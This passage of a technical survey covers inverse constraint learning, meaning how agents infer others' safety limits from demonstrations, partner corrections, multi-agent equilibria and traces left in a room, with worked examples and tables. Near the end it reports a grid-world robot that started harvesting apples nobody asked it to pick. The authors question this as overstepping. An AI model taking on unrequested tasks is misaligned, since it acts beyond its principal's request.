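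The number β in the last section allows for some carelessness. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, require only that the demonstrations be safe. Suppose one demonstrated policy uses 1 unit of energy on average, another uses 3, and both satisfy an unknown bound. An agent that picks between them by tossing a coin uses 2 on average, so it also satisfies the bound. Their method allows only such mixtures. They prove that this is the largest set of policies anyone can guarantee to be safe from safe demonstrations, since for any policy outside it, some limit fits all the demonstrations but forbids that policy.

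The agent then knows what is certainly allowed but not what is forbidden. Lindner and colleagues must again assume that the demonstrators are nearly optimal to prove that the agent eventually does as well as the true limit permits. Kim and colleagues' guarantees also cover suboptimal demonstrators, but they do not show that the agent has found the right limit.

The method of Lindner and colleagues doesn't require knowledge of the demonstrators' rewards either. Their example is drivers with different destinations and tastes who all keep their distance from other cars. With most other methods, assuming the wrong reward produces the wrong limit. If a parent takes the long way to the kitchen to check on a sleeping baby, a robot that assumes the parent only wants to get there quickly will mark the short way as forbidden. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from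 Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe the same error in their own method, which compares demonstrators with a controller that pursues the task without regard to safety. If demonstrators depart from that controller for reasons other than the limit, the learned limit can be too large.

Observed behaviour can reveal a limit only when the limit is binding, meaning that its holder's best plan without the limit would break it. A colleague who refuses to work on Sundays gives no sign of it at a company where nobody is asked to work on Sundays. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the condition precisely for actions the demonstrator never takes. If such an action would have earned more reward, the learner must give it a higher cost than the demonstrator's usual cost. If it would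 have earned no more, the reward already explains why the demonstrator avoided it, and the learner must not add a cost.

This rule keeps the learner from inferring many false limits, but it also makes the learner miss the colleague's limit on Sundays. That limit starts to matter when a scheduling assistant has a new and urgent task and proposes a Sunday for it. Watching people do more kinds of task helps, because a limit that doesn't restrict what they do in one task may do so in another.

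### Why a reward and a limit can stand in for each other

Even if all five premises hold, several limits may fit what the learner has seen. A limit is identifiable when it is the only one that fits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why the same problem arises for rewards. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour, any recording of that behaviour is equally probable under both, so no estimator can use the recordings alone to tell the rewards apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same, and these include any change in places where the demonstrator never goes. This is a problem for learning a limit, because the forbidden places are among those the demonstrator never visits.

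The same problem makes it hard to tell a penalty from a ban. In an example by Yue and colleagues, a demonstrator always takes a detour worth 1 point instead of a direct route worth 2. The direct route passes a particular spot, and the choice could be explained by a ban on that spot or by any penalty of more than 1 point for passing it. Suppose one learner infers a penalty of 1.5 points and another infers a ban, and both then move to a place where the direct route is worth 2.5 points and the detour 0.5. The first learner will take the direct route, which is still worth 1 point after the penalty, and the second will take the detour.

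| Place | Learned | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Penalty | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 | Detour |
| Original | Ban | Not allowed | 1 | Detour |
| New | Penalty | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 | 0.5 | Direct route |
| New | Ban | Not allowed | 0.5 | Detour |

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four grid worlds. In the new settings, reaching the goal earned 2 to 15 times as much as before, and the agents moved at random on 10% of steps instead of 5%. Agents with a learned penalty broke the limit in these settings, while those with a learned limit kept to it and earned as much as a demonstrator. However, the bound on the number of samples needed is 1/(1 − γ)² times as large for learning a limit as for learning a penalty, which is 100 times when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the safety guarantee covers only hard limits.

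Hugessen and colleagues disagree that the simpler method loses anything. They prove that, for a broad class of limits, learning the limit reduces to learning a reward. They think the learned penalty can still serve as a limit in a new task if the agent rescales it. The two positions are compatible, because the agent in the table goes wrong by keeping the penalty's weight fixed. If it had to keep the learned penalty at or below zero, it would raise the weight until the weighted penalty exceeded 2 points, and would then take the detour.

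Recordings from the original place fit both a fixed penalty and a ban, so somebody has to tell the agent which is right. If the owner of the spot merely disliked traffic and the fixed penalty of 1.5 was correct, the direct route in the new place still scores 1 point after the penalty, compared with 0.5 for the other route, and a ban loses half a point on every trip.

With a soft limit, a penalty may fail even in the original place. For the delivery robot from the first section, a penalty of 80 points per knock makes the two routes equally good. Taking the short route on the permitted 40% of trips is then optimal, but so is taking it every time, which breaks the limit. The penalty also has to rise with the stakes, so one that suits an ordinary delivery will not suit an urgent one. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that in some problems every reward the learner could infer has some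 unsafe optimal policies, and that a penalty that works for two tasks at once may not exist.

### Recovering a reward that carries over

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the limit and must find the reward. In one example, a demonstrator chooses between action A, worth 0, and action B, worth 2, and also gets a bonus for variety. The demonstrator would choose B 88% of the time without a limit, but a limit holds them to 75%.

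A learner that ignores the cap infers that B is worth about 1.1 more than A. A learner that knows about the cap can infer only that B is worth at least 1.1 more, because an agent with a stronger preference for B would also choose it 75% of the time. The true difference is 2, but a difference of 5 would also fit the observations. If somebody removes the cap, agents with differences of 1.1, 2 and 5 choose B 75%, 88% and 99% of the time, respectively.

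Potential shaping, like the limit, hides the agent's reward from a learner observing its behaviour. The agent receives η(s) points on leaving state s and loses γη(s′) on arriving at the next state s′, where η can be any function of the state. Over a whole run, these amounts cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, so the agent behaves as it did before. But the learner works with averages over the next state, and if the probabilities of moving between states change, these amounts may no longer cancel.

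Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a recovered reward carries over to nearby dynamics and to every possible bound if and only if it equals the true reward plus the same constant everywhere. The proof assumes a bonus for variety of a suitable kind, and that a learner's candidate rewards include the true one. They also give a condition under which the learner finds the true reward exactly:

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\Phi,\ E-\gamma P,\ \Psi]\;=\;\operatorname{rank}\,\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\,[E-\gamma P,\ \Psi]$$

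The columns of Φ are the features from which the learner builds its candidate rewards. P holds the probabilities of moving between states, E matches each state with its actions, and E − γP generates all the shaping changes. Ψ holds the costs that define the limits. The condition holds when no nonzero combination of features is also a combination of shaping changes and limit costs. So the learner must already know enough about which rewards are possible to exclude the changes it couldn't detect. Checking the condition requires knowing both the dynamics and the limits.

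They tested this on a grid of 36 squares with two areas where a limit capped the agent's time. One learner met the condition by assuming that rewards could lie only on the 20 edge squares. Another didn't meet it, because it allowed rewards on any square. When the researchers lifted the limits, the first learner did practically as well as the demonstrator, and the second fell short by 0.0017. Two other learners, which ignored the limits and tried to explain everything with a single reward, fell short by 0.29 and 0.59. The worse of these had been only 0.01 behind while the limits were in force, so imitating the demonstrator closely under the limits didn't mean that a learner's reward would work well without them.

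An agent watching strangers often knows neither the reward nor the limit, and faces both problems at once.

### The point where a crash becomes unavoidable

Some limits cannot be identified even when the learner knows the reward and the demonstrator is perfect. Qadri and colleagues use the example of driving through a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set, F, contains the states in which the limit is already broken, which here means the car has hit a tree. The backward reachable tube, BRT(F), contains all the states from which the driver can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision, even with the best possible steering and braking. A car one metre from a trunk at full speed is in the tube but not yet in the failure set.

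Their lemma compares a driver who avoids the failure set with one who avoids the whole tube. If P(π) measures how well policy π performs, then

$$\underset{\pi\ \text{never enters}\ F}{\arg\max}\ P(\pi)\;=\;\underset{\pi\ \text{never enters}\ \mathrm{BRT}(F)}{\arg\max}\ P(\pi)$$

Any car that enters the tube goes on to hit a tree, and the tube includes the failure set, where the car is hitting a tree. A driver therefore avoids hitting trees if and only if they stay out of the tube. This means that a rule against hitting trees and a rule against entering the tube permit the same driving, so the best driving under each is the same. Recordings of safe drivers therefore cannot show whether the drivers had in mind the trees or the larger regions around them.

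A learning algorithm still has to return something, and a second result shows that it returns the tube. The learner begins with a plan that has no limits and that reaches every state with some probability. It then trains a classifier to separate the states that its own plan visits from those that the demonstrator visits. The best possible classifier gives state s the score

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{plan}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)}$$

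where ρ measures how often each of them visits s. Inside the tube the demonstrator's figure is zero, so the score is infinite. Outside the tube the score is finite, provided that the demonstrator sometimes visits every safe state. No real driver does this, but recordings of many different trips can come close.

To test the result, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to get past a round obstacle while disturbances pushed them. The nimble car could reverse at a speed of 0.9, enough to escape a push of up to 0.6 along each axis. The sluggish one turned less than half as fast and could reverse at only 0.1. The researchers computed the true tubes numerically and ran the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues on about 200 trips with different starts and goals. The limit learned for each car resembled its tube, which was close to the obstacle itself for the nimble car and larger for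 the sluggish one. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to states that too few trips had covered. They also note that earlier studies had given the impression that the methods recover the true limit because those studies commonly used agile robots, for which the tube and the failure set nearly coincide.

For some purposes, such as building a safety filter, the tube is more useful than the locations of the trees. A safety filter has to step in while a collision can still be avoided, and one based only on the trees' locations would act too late. Yang and Sibai use the learned set to train such filters. In four simulated systems, these filters outperformed two rival methods that also learn from demonstrations, and did about as well as filters trained with correct labels.

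### Using a limit learned from another body

The tube depends on how well the vehicle can turn and brake, even though the trees are the same for every vehicle. A vehicle with speed v and braking rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. A car heading straight for a tree at 10 metres per second, and able to slow down by 5 metres per second every second, needs 10 metres. A van with the same brakes and twice the weight slows half as fast, so it needs 20 metres from the same speed.

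If an agent learns the limit from recordings of the car, it will treat 10 metres per second as an acceptable speed until 10 metres from the tree. If it then drives the van and uses the limit only as a last-moment check, the van starts braking at 10 metres and hits the tree at about 7 metres per second. If the agent instead plans ahead with a correct model of the van, it knows that it must start braking at 20 metres to stay out of the forbidden states, and it stops in time. Qadri and colleagues assume an agent that plans ahead in this way, so they predict that a less agile vehicle may sometimes be more cautious than necessary, not that it will crash. In this straight-line example, the van is no more cautious than it needs to be.

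When an agent driving the car uses a limit learned from the van, the limit is too strict even if the agent plans ahead. At 15 metres from the tree, the car could safely travel at 12.2 metres per second, but the learned limit allows only 8.7. On a winding track, the forbidden regions around neighbouring trees might close a gap that the car could easily drive through, and the task would look impossible.

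These two errors harm different people. If the tree stands in someone else's garden, a limit that is too small for the van harms the tree's owner, while one that is too large for the car harms the agent's principal.

Qadri and colleagues derived these consequences mathematically and did not test a limit learned from one car on the other. Yue and colleagues give a more general bound for hard limits, showing that a learned cost remains nearly optimal when the new dynamics are similar to the old ones and the original errors were small. The bound assumes that the true limit is the same in both settings and that the agents visit every permitted state often enough.

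One remedy is to learn the limit in terms that don't depend on the vehicle, such as the position of the trunk, instead of combinations of position and speed. Another, which Qadri and colleagues propose for future work, is to learn a limit from each of several vehicles and keep only the states that all of them forbid. This would remove regions that are dangerous only for clumsy vehicles. But if one of the learned limits mistakenly leaves out part of a tree, the combined limit leaves it out too. The result also depends on the nimblest vehicle in the collection. Combining the car's limit with the van's gives the car's, which still begins 10 metres from the tree at a speed of 10 metres per second.

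## Inferring a partner's limits while acting together

An agent that learns from recordings can finish learning before it acts, and its mistakes in a simulator harm nobody. Suppose instead that two robots with no recordings of each other are carrying a sofa, and only the rear one has detected an obstacle. The front robot has seconds to infer the obstacle's position from how the rear robot moves, while still carrying the sofa. Its own steps also change what it observes, because the rear robot reacts to them as well as to the obstacle. If the front robot guesses wrong, it may hit the obstacle before it gets another clue.

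Working with a partner has an advantage over watching a stranger because the partner can move in ways that make its limit easier to learn, and can leave extra room until the agent has learned it.

### Locating an obstacle from a correction

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the rear robot's safety filter corrects any planned action that fails the condition

$$h(s_{\text{next}})\ \ge\ (1-\kappa)\,h(s_{\text{now}}),\qquad h(s)=\lVert s-\theta\rVert^{2}-r^{2}$$

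As before, s is the robot's position, θ is the obstacle's centre and r is the safety radius, so h is zero at the edge of the safety circle and grows with distance from the obstacle. κ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of h that the robot may use up in one step, so the robot slows down well before it reaches the edge.

For example, suppose the centre of an obstacle is 7 metres ahead of the robot, its radius is 1 metre, and κ is 0.5. At the start h is 49 − 1 = 48, so after the next step it must be at least 24, which requires the robot to stay at least 5 metres from the centre. The robot had planned to advance 3 metres, so the filter cuts this to 2.

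The front robot can run this calculation backwards. The filter makes the smallest change that works, so it pushes the rear robot in the direction in which h rises fastest, directly away from the obstacle. If d is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the push, the obstacle lies the opposite way, at some distance t from the rear robot's new position:

$$\theta=s_{\text{next}}-t\,d$$

To find t, the front robot uses the fact that the smallest sufficient change only just meets the condition, so its two sides are equal. Writing e for the old position minus the new one, this gives

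$$\kappa t^{2}-2(1-\kappa)(e\cdot d)\,t-(1-\kappa)\lVert e\rVert^{2}-\kappa r^{2}=0$$

The first coefficient is positive and the constant term is negative, so the equation always has exactly one positive solution. In the example, e and d both point backwards, e · d is 2, and the equation simplifies to t² − 4t − 5 = 0. The positive solution is 5, which correctly puts the obstacle 5 metres ahead of the rear robot's new position.

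The size of the correction does not appear in the equation. If the rear robot had planned to advance 4 metres, the filter would still have stopped it at 2, and the equation would have given the same answer. The correction gives the direction of the obstacle, and the step that the filter allowed gives its distance.

But the equation contains r and κ, so the front robot has to know both in advance. If it assumes a radius of 2 metres, it places the obstacle about 5.5 metres ahead, a small error. If it assumes a κ of 0.25, it places the obstacle 13 metres ahead and overestimates the distance by 8 metres. The method locates the obstacle but has to be given the margin and the rate of approach, which the partner or its owner chose.

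### When one correction is enough

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a single correction fixes the unknown numbers, at least among nearby values, if three conditions hold:

1. The limit is binding at that step, so it changed the planned action.
2. The robot's controls can push it in at least as many independent directions as there are unknown numbers. A trolley on a rail can only speed up or slow down, so its corrections cannot show how far to one side an obstacle lies.
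3. The push changes when the unknown numbers change. A long straight wall fails this test if the unknown is a particular point on the wall, because the wall pushes the robot the same way wherever that point is.

Round obstacles always meet the third condition, and for them the answer is unique everywhere, not just among nearby values.

When the robots are carrying something, the filter must also keep them within a certain distance of each other, so a correction has more than one possible cause. On a flat floor, the front robot has three equations and four unknowns: two coordinates for the obstacle, and the strength of the push from each of the two limits. Nguyen and colleagues start from the answer for an obstacle alone and search around it for values that nearly satisfy the equations. They prove that the search settles on an answer, but this does not prove that the answer is the obstacle's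 true position, because there are more unknowns than equations. In a simulated test, the search succeeded from most starting guesses, whereas a rival method succeeded only from guesses close to the obstacle.

The front robot also ignores very small corrections and any that the carrying distance alone would explain.

### Taking turns and leaving extra room

To stay in formation, each robot needs to know where the others will be next, and it can't if they are dodging obstacles it hasn't detected. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have the robots take turns. At each step, one robot demonstrates by acting on everything it knows, while the others learn and act only on obstacles that the whole team knows about. Every robot has to know whose turn it is. Oddly, a robot that isn't demonstrating ignores any obstacle that only it knows about.

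The learners still need protection before they have learned anything. The demonstrator provides it by using a larger safety radius:

$$r_{\text{demo}}=r+(d+\varepsilon)$$

Here d is the intended distance between the robots and ε is how much the actual distance may differ from it. If r is 0.5 metres, d is 2 metres and ε is 0.1 metres, the demonstrator stays 2.6 metres from the obstacle's centre. The learner is never more than 2.1 metres from the demonstrator, so it stays at least 0.5 metres from the centre.

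This works even if the learner never infers anything, so the protection comes from the holder's caution rather than the learner's skill. But it requires more floor space. A robot on its own could pass between two obstacles with centres 1 metre apart, while the demonstrator needs 5.2 metres. In a furnished room the pair may have to take a much longer route, or may find none, to the detriment of the person who wants the sofa moved.

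The proof also relies on the demonstrator keeping the larger distance at every step, which it can do only for obstacles it knows about. If no correction occurs during the rear robot's turn, the front robot takes its turn still unaware of the obstacle.

For a second team crossing the room, the demonstrator widens the radius by the maximum distance that team could travel in one time step. At 1.5 metres per second and a tenth of a second per step, that is 15 centimetres.

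### Simulated teams and two quadrupeds

Nguyen and colleagues simulated 100 runs in which a pair of robots crossed a floor with two or three randomly placed obstacles. They compared their inference method with input matching, which tries obstacle positions until the filter reproduces the partner's action. They also compared the gradual filter described above with a plain one that only forbids entering the safety circle. The table gives averages per run, except for the share of obstacles found.

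| Filter | Inference | Collisions | False obstacles | Position error | Obstacles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Inverting the filter | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.001 | 90% |
| Gradual | Input matching | 0.4 | 7.4 | 1.497 | 80% |
| Plain | Inverting the filter | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.002 | 19% |
| Plain | Input matching | 6.7 | 0.0 | none found | 0% |

With the gradual filter, the robots mostly avoided collisions under both inference methods. But input matching also inferred more than seven nonexistent obstacles per run, each closing off floor they could have used.

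The choice of filter mattered even more. With the plain filter, the demonstrator often reacted only after the learner had hit the obstacle, so the best inference method found just 19% of the obstacles. A learner depends on its partner to react early, and a better inference algorithm does little to make up for a late reaction.

The researchers also tested two Unitree Go2s, dog-sized four-legged robots, joined by a rope. Only the rear robot had information about the obstacles. In one test the pair walked round a circular object, and in the other they passed through a gap between two walls. Both times, the front robot located the obstacles before reaching them. This shows that the calculation is fast enough for real machines, but two demonstrations on one floor, with motion-capture cameras tracking both robots, provide little evidence of how often it would fail in a house.

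### Knowing what the partner had planned

All of this requires the learner to observe both the action its partner planned and the corrected action. The corrected action is easier to observe because it shows in how the partner moves. The partner never carries out the planned action, so a camera cannot record it.

The method makes more sense if the learner can work out its partner's plan for itself. A partner that could transmit its plan could just as easily transmit the obstacle's position, since each is two numbers on a flat floor. In the algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues, a planner that ignores obstacles computes every robot's planned action from the team's goals, so a robot with the same planner and goals knows what its partner meant to do. This is a stricter form of the familiar premise that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward, because the learner has to predict each individual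 step.

Small errors in the prediction can cause large errors in the obstacle's inferred position. In the example with the obstacle 7 metres ahead, suppose the front robot wrongly predicts that its partner planned to drift half a metre to the left while advancing 3 metres. It then interprets the correction as a push backwards and to the right, and places the obstacle 2.2 metres from its true position. With a safety radius of 1 metre, the robot would treat the real obstacle's centre as free floor.

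If the partner slows down because its battery is low, the front robot infers an obstacle that isn't there. A partner that brakes harder than it needs to, by mistake or on purpose, makes an obstacle seem closer than it is.

The method therefore suits identical robots from one supplier. A human partner has no published planner or fixed κ, and nobody has shown that the equations would work on human movements.

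### When each partner adjusts to the other

Turn-taking keeps the partner's corrections simple, but in most encounters the partners don't take turns. When two robots swap corners of a room, both swerve, and how far each swerves depends on the other. The limit may also concern the partners themselves, such as a minimum distance between them.

Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, learn limits of this kind from recordings of whole encounters. They assume that each encounter is at a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by slightly changing its own course while the others kept to theirs. Let ξ be the joint run of all the agents and ξ with the superscript i the part that agent i controls. J is that agent's cost, such as the roughness of its path, and its limit has the form g ≤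 0 with an unknown parameter θ. Leaving out the equations of motion and any limits the learner already knows, an equilibrium requires for every agent that

$$\nabla_{\xi^{i}}J^{i}(\xi)+\lambda^{i}\,\nabla_{\xi^{i}}g^{i}(\xi,\theta)=0,\qquad \lambda^{i}\ge 0,\qquad \lambda^{i}g^{i}(\xi,\theta)=0$$

The left-hand equation is the balance that Papadimitriou and Li used for a single demonstrator, in which the limit's force, of strength λ, cancels the pull towards a lower-cost run. The right-hand equation means that this force can be nonzero only when the agent is on the limit's boundary. Here the learner writes both conditions for each agent and looks for parameters that satisfy all of them at once.

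Inferring each agent's limits separately gives wrong answers. In one simulation with three quadcopter drones, the second drone had to stay at least 8 units from the others. It came that close to the first drone but stayed 9 units from the third because the third drone's own limit was stricter. A method that treats the other drones as moving obstacles cannot explain both distances. If the second drone's limit were 9, it would have come too close to the first drone, and if it were 8, it would have stayed needlessly far from the third. Zhang and colleagues recovered the limit of 8 and correctly attributed the wider gap to the third drone's limit.

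### A search with yes-or-no choices

Many limits contain an "or". To stay outside a box around its partner, a robot must be beyond the left side, or the right, or the front, or the back. Zhang and colleagues give each side a variable z that is 1 if the robot is relying on that side and 0 if not, and require

$$a\cdot\xi\ \ge\ b(\theta)-M(1-z)$$

with at least one z equal to 1 at every moment. Here a gives the direction of the side, b its unknown position, and M is a very large number. When z is 1, the robot has to be beyond that side. When z is 0, the right-hand side is so low that the condition has no effect. More variables of this kind handle the rule that a limit pushes only at its boundary. The result is a mixed-integer programme, a search over both ordinary numbers and yes-or-no choices, for which fast commercial solvers exist.

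For round limits, the solver took 0.03 seconds with two agents and 6.24 seconds with a hundred. A tilted four-sided limit took 55 seconds with two agents, so the shape of the limit can matter more than the number of agents. Fifty-five seconds is too slow for a robot whose partner has just swerved, but fast enough for robots that meet every day and can learn between encounters.

### Planning with what the recordings leave open

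Several values of θ may fit the same recordings, and Zhang and colleagues keep all of them. They call a run guaranteed safe if all of these values allow it, and guaranteed unsafe if all of them forbid it. If the recordings fit every minimum distance from 50 to 60 centimetres, a run that keeps the robots at least 60 centimetres apart is guaranteed safe, one that brings them within 50 is guaranteed unsafe, and anything in between is undecided.

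The true value always fits the recordings, so it is among the values that remain. The true limit therefore allows any run that all of these values allow. These guaranteed safe runs are an inner approximation, meaning a subset of the runs that are safe. In one simulation, a plan based on a single best guess broke the limit, while a plan that satisfied all the remaining values kept to it.

The proof assumes that the recordings are exact equilibria, that the learner knows what the agents wanted, and that the true limit has a shape the learner considers. In separate simulations that relaxed some of these assumptions, the method recovered an unknown weight in the agents' costs along with their limit, and it approximated an elliptical limit reasonably well with three boxes.

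One partner's limit can also hide another's. With only the second and third drones in the air, the gap would never have fallen below 9 units, and any limit below 9 would have fitted the second drone's behaviour. Its limit of 8 could be inferred only because the first drone was flying too. Zhang and colleagues prove in general that no recording can determine a limit that the other limits always prevent the partners from reaching.

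They also compared their method with one that treats avoidance as a penalty in each agent's cost function. Across 100 encounters with different starts and goals, plans based on the learned penalty broke the limit 36% of the time, while plans based on the learned limit never did. Each plan took about 100 milliseconds to produce with the learned limit and 69 milliseconds with the penalty.

In the hardware tests, two small wheeled robots swapped opposite corners of a square. The method recovered a round limit from three recordings. It learned a box-shaped limit from two, but less accurately, because the robots had not moved quite optimally. Its new plans still kept to both limits. A third limit required the pursuing robot to keep the leader in view, which it did while the leader drove along a half-circle and a wave. Real runs are never exact equilibria, so the researchers had the solver minimise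 the deviation from equilibrium instead of requiring it to be zero. The safety proof does not cover that version, so the hardware results support the method but not its safety guarantee.

Inverting a safety filter and learning from equilibria both require knowing the robots' equations of motion. In later work on learning without unsafe data, Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a model of the motion to the demonstrations, but they did this only in simulation and for one demonstrator at a time.

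### Learners who each see part of the picture

Several robots in a warehouse may each have recorded a few encounters, but privacy rules or slow networks may stop them from pooling their recordings. In Liu and Zhu's *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*, learners that observe a cooperating team from outside instead exchange estimates of the team's rewards and limits. Each learner averages the estimates it receives, adjusts the result to fit its own recordings better, and passes it on.

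Liu and Zhu prove that the learners eventually agree, and that their shared estimate comes close to a point where no small change would fit the combined recordings better. Such a point may not be the true limit. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(log K), where K is the number of steps the learners spend on each inner calculation. Halving the bound would mean going from 100 steps to 100 million, although the learners may do better in practice.

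If learners exchange their estimates of a limit instead of the recordings, the recordings stay private but the limit does not. A holder who did not mind one robot detecting a habit may not want it shared across the whole warehouse.

The nested calculations are too slow if new recordings keep arriving. In *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations*, Liu and Zhu therefore have each learner update its estimates of the reward and the limit only once per new recording. They prove that the learners still come to agree, and that total violations grow more slowly than the number of rounds, at a rate that depends on a setting between 0.5 and 1. At 0.75, running sixteen times as many rounds multiplies total violations by about eight, so the average per round falls by half.

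## Inferring the limits of absent people from traces and norms

A robot in an empty house has no residents to watch and no recordings of them, but it can look for evidence of their limits in the house itself. If a vase has stood for years on the direct path from the bedroom to the kitchen and is still whole, the residents have probably been walking round it. The robot can also draw on general norms, since few households want visitors to break their vases. Such norms are easier to learn than traces, which can be hard to interpret, but the traces come from the household itself, which may not share the norms.

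### What an intact vase shows

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) treat the present state of a room, s₀, as the last frame of a recording whose earlier frames are missing. They ask how probable this frame is under each candidate reward θ, which may include a penalty for broken vases. Since the robot doesn't know what the resident did, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have ended in s₀:

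$$P(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0} P(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

T is the number of steps the resident has taken. Like the demonstrator in Scobee and Sastry, the resident follows a policy π that usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes the room's current state most probable.

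Suppose the direct path to the kitchen takes four steps and breaks the vase, the detour takes six, and each step subtracts one point. With β at 1, a resident who doesn't care about the vase takes the detour on 12% of trips, while one who would lose 5 points by breaking it takes the detour on 95%. But the vase may also be intact because the resident spent the whole time in the study.

| Past | Intact if resident doesn't care | Intact if resident cares | Chance that resident cares, starting from 50% |
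|---|---|---|---|
| One trip to the kitchen | 12% | 95% | 89% |
| No trip | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Either, with equal probability | 56% | 98% | 64% |

The bottom row sums over the possible pasts. If the robot knew of two trips, the probability that the resident cares would rise to 98%. But as long as there is an even chance that nobody went near the vase, its survival can never raise that probability above two thirds, however long the resident has lived there.

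A clean carpet also suggests that the resident minds people walking on it, but only if walking would have left a mark. In Shah and colleagues' test room, walking left no mark, so the room looked the same whether or not the resident minded. If the rug in the earlier sections were pale, it would show footprints more clearly, and finding it clean would be better evidence that its owner minds.

### Tests in small worlds

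Shah and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds small enough for a computer to go through every possible past. The robot knew how each world worked and which features might matter, such as the number of broken vases, but its reward was incomplete. When sent to a door, it walked around a vase that its reward didn't include. It also avoided stepping on a toy train, and it correctly gave no importance to the train's position on the track, since the train moved by itself.

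In another world, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. The robot inferred that the resident, Alice, wanted the train to run, and used the second battery to keep it going. Methods that penalise any change to the world failed when the reward didn't include the train. In a fourth world, the robot saw two apples in a basket and began to harvest more, though nobody had asked it to. Shah and colleagues doubt that robots should take on tasks in this way. The doubt is stronger when the robot works for someone other than the resident, because a half-full basket doesn't give a visitor permission to pick the apples.

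The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot inferred almost no penalty for breaking the vase, and broke it on the way to a different door. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, the robot considered pasts in which she would have had to pass the vase, so it went around.

The robot also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, the robot can infer little from the room. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid but misjudges her tasks, because it would infer that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps didn't want them much.

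In every case the method returns a penalty, which the robot weights and adds to its task reward. As with other learned penalties, an urgent enough task can outweigh it.

### Running the past backwards

A robot with many joints has too many possible pasts to add up. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead train neural networks to guess the action and state that came just before a given state. By repeating the guess, the program runs backwards from the present. It then runs forwards again from the earlier states, acting as the current θ would recommend, and changes θ in the direction

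$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{backward runs}}\ \sum_t\phi(s_t)\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{forward runs}}\ \sum_t\phi(s_t)$$

where φ lists the features of a state, which another network has learned. Suppose the current guess is that the resident likes broken vases. The forward runs then break the vase, while the backward runs start from an intact one and keep it. The difference lowers the reward for breaking it.

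The researchers gave the program snapshots of simulated robots, including the speeds of their joints. The program scored 4,591 after learning from one snapshot of a half-cheetah running forwards, and 6,917 after learning from ten. The agent in the snapshots scored 13,236. A simpler method that rewards only resemblance to the snapshots scored 6,466 with one snapshot and 6,245 with ten, so a program can learn a good deal from these snapshots without reasoning about the past. But the simpler method produced nothing like balancing on the front leg, a skill the full method learned fairly well from a single snapshot.

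These are skills rather than limits. To test limits, Lindner and colleagues went back to the grid worlds with hand-picked features, and their program behaved correctly wherever the exact method had. That supports the approximation, but it doesn't show that a robot could find the limits in a furnished house. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the same premise, describing a Minecraft world that a human player improves for a long time before an AI agent arrives.

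### When traces mislead

A room may look as it does because its owner hasn't finished with it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess is weak evidence of how clean he would like it. A recent change may also leave no trace. If the owner of a box put glasses in it last night, the corridor looks the same as it did yesterday. If the vase arrived this morning, a robot that assumes it has survived years of trips will be far too confident in what it infers.

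People also arrange things for reasons unrelated to limits. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, distinguish four: the object fits the space, it is within easy reach, it belongs with related objects, or people would expect to find it there. A mug may be at the back of a shelf because it is precious, or because its owner prefers another mug.

Most rooms have had several people in them, whereas the methods above assume one. The traces may be the work of a cleaner or a previous tenant. Even if they do reveal a limit, the robot may not know whose it is. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, by Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), presents a robot that estimates who owns an object from its position, its colour and when each person last handled it. If somebody then forbids an action on the object, the robot updates the estimate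 for each person A:

$$P(\text{A owns it}\mid\text{forbidden})=\frac{P(\text{forbidden}\mid\text{A owns it})\,P(\text{A owns it})}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

Suppose the robot's only rule is that it must not throw away things that people own. It estimates a 50% chance that Alexis owns a mug and, independently, a 20% chance that Blake does. The chance that at least one of them owns it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%. If a passer-by stops the robot from throwing the mug away, the chance that Alexis owns it rises to 0.5/0.6 = 83%, and the chance that Blake does rises to 33%. These add up to more than 100% because the two may share the mug.

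### Learning the rules of a population

When everyone in a canteen carries their tray to a distant rack, a shared rule explains this better than a shared enjoyment of carrying trays. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 people to judge stories of this kind. Participants became less confident that there was a tray rule when a diner left a tray behind, and more confident again when another person asked the diner to return it.

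Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that reason in this way. A newcomer assumes that everyone else knows the same rules and mostly keeps them while pursuing their own interests. It holds a separate probability for each possible rule ν and updates it after each step:

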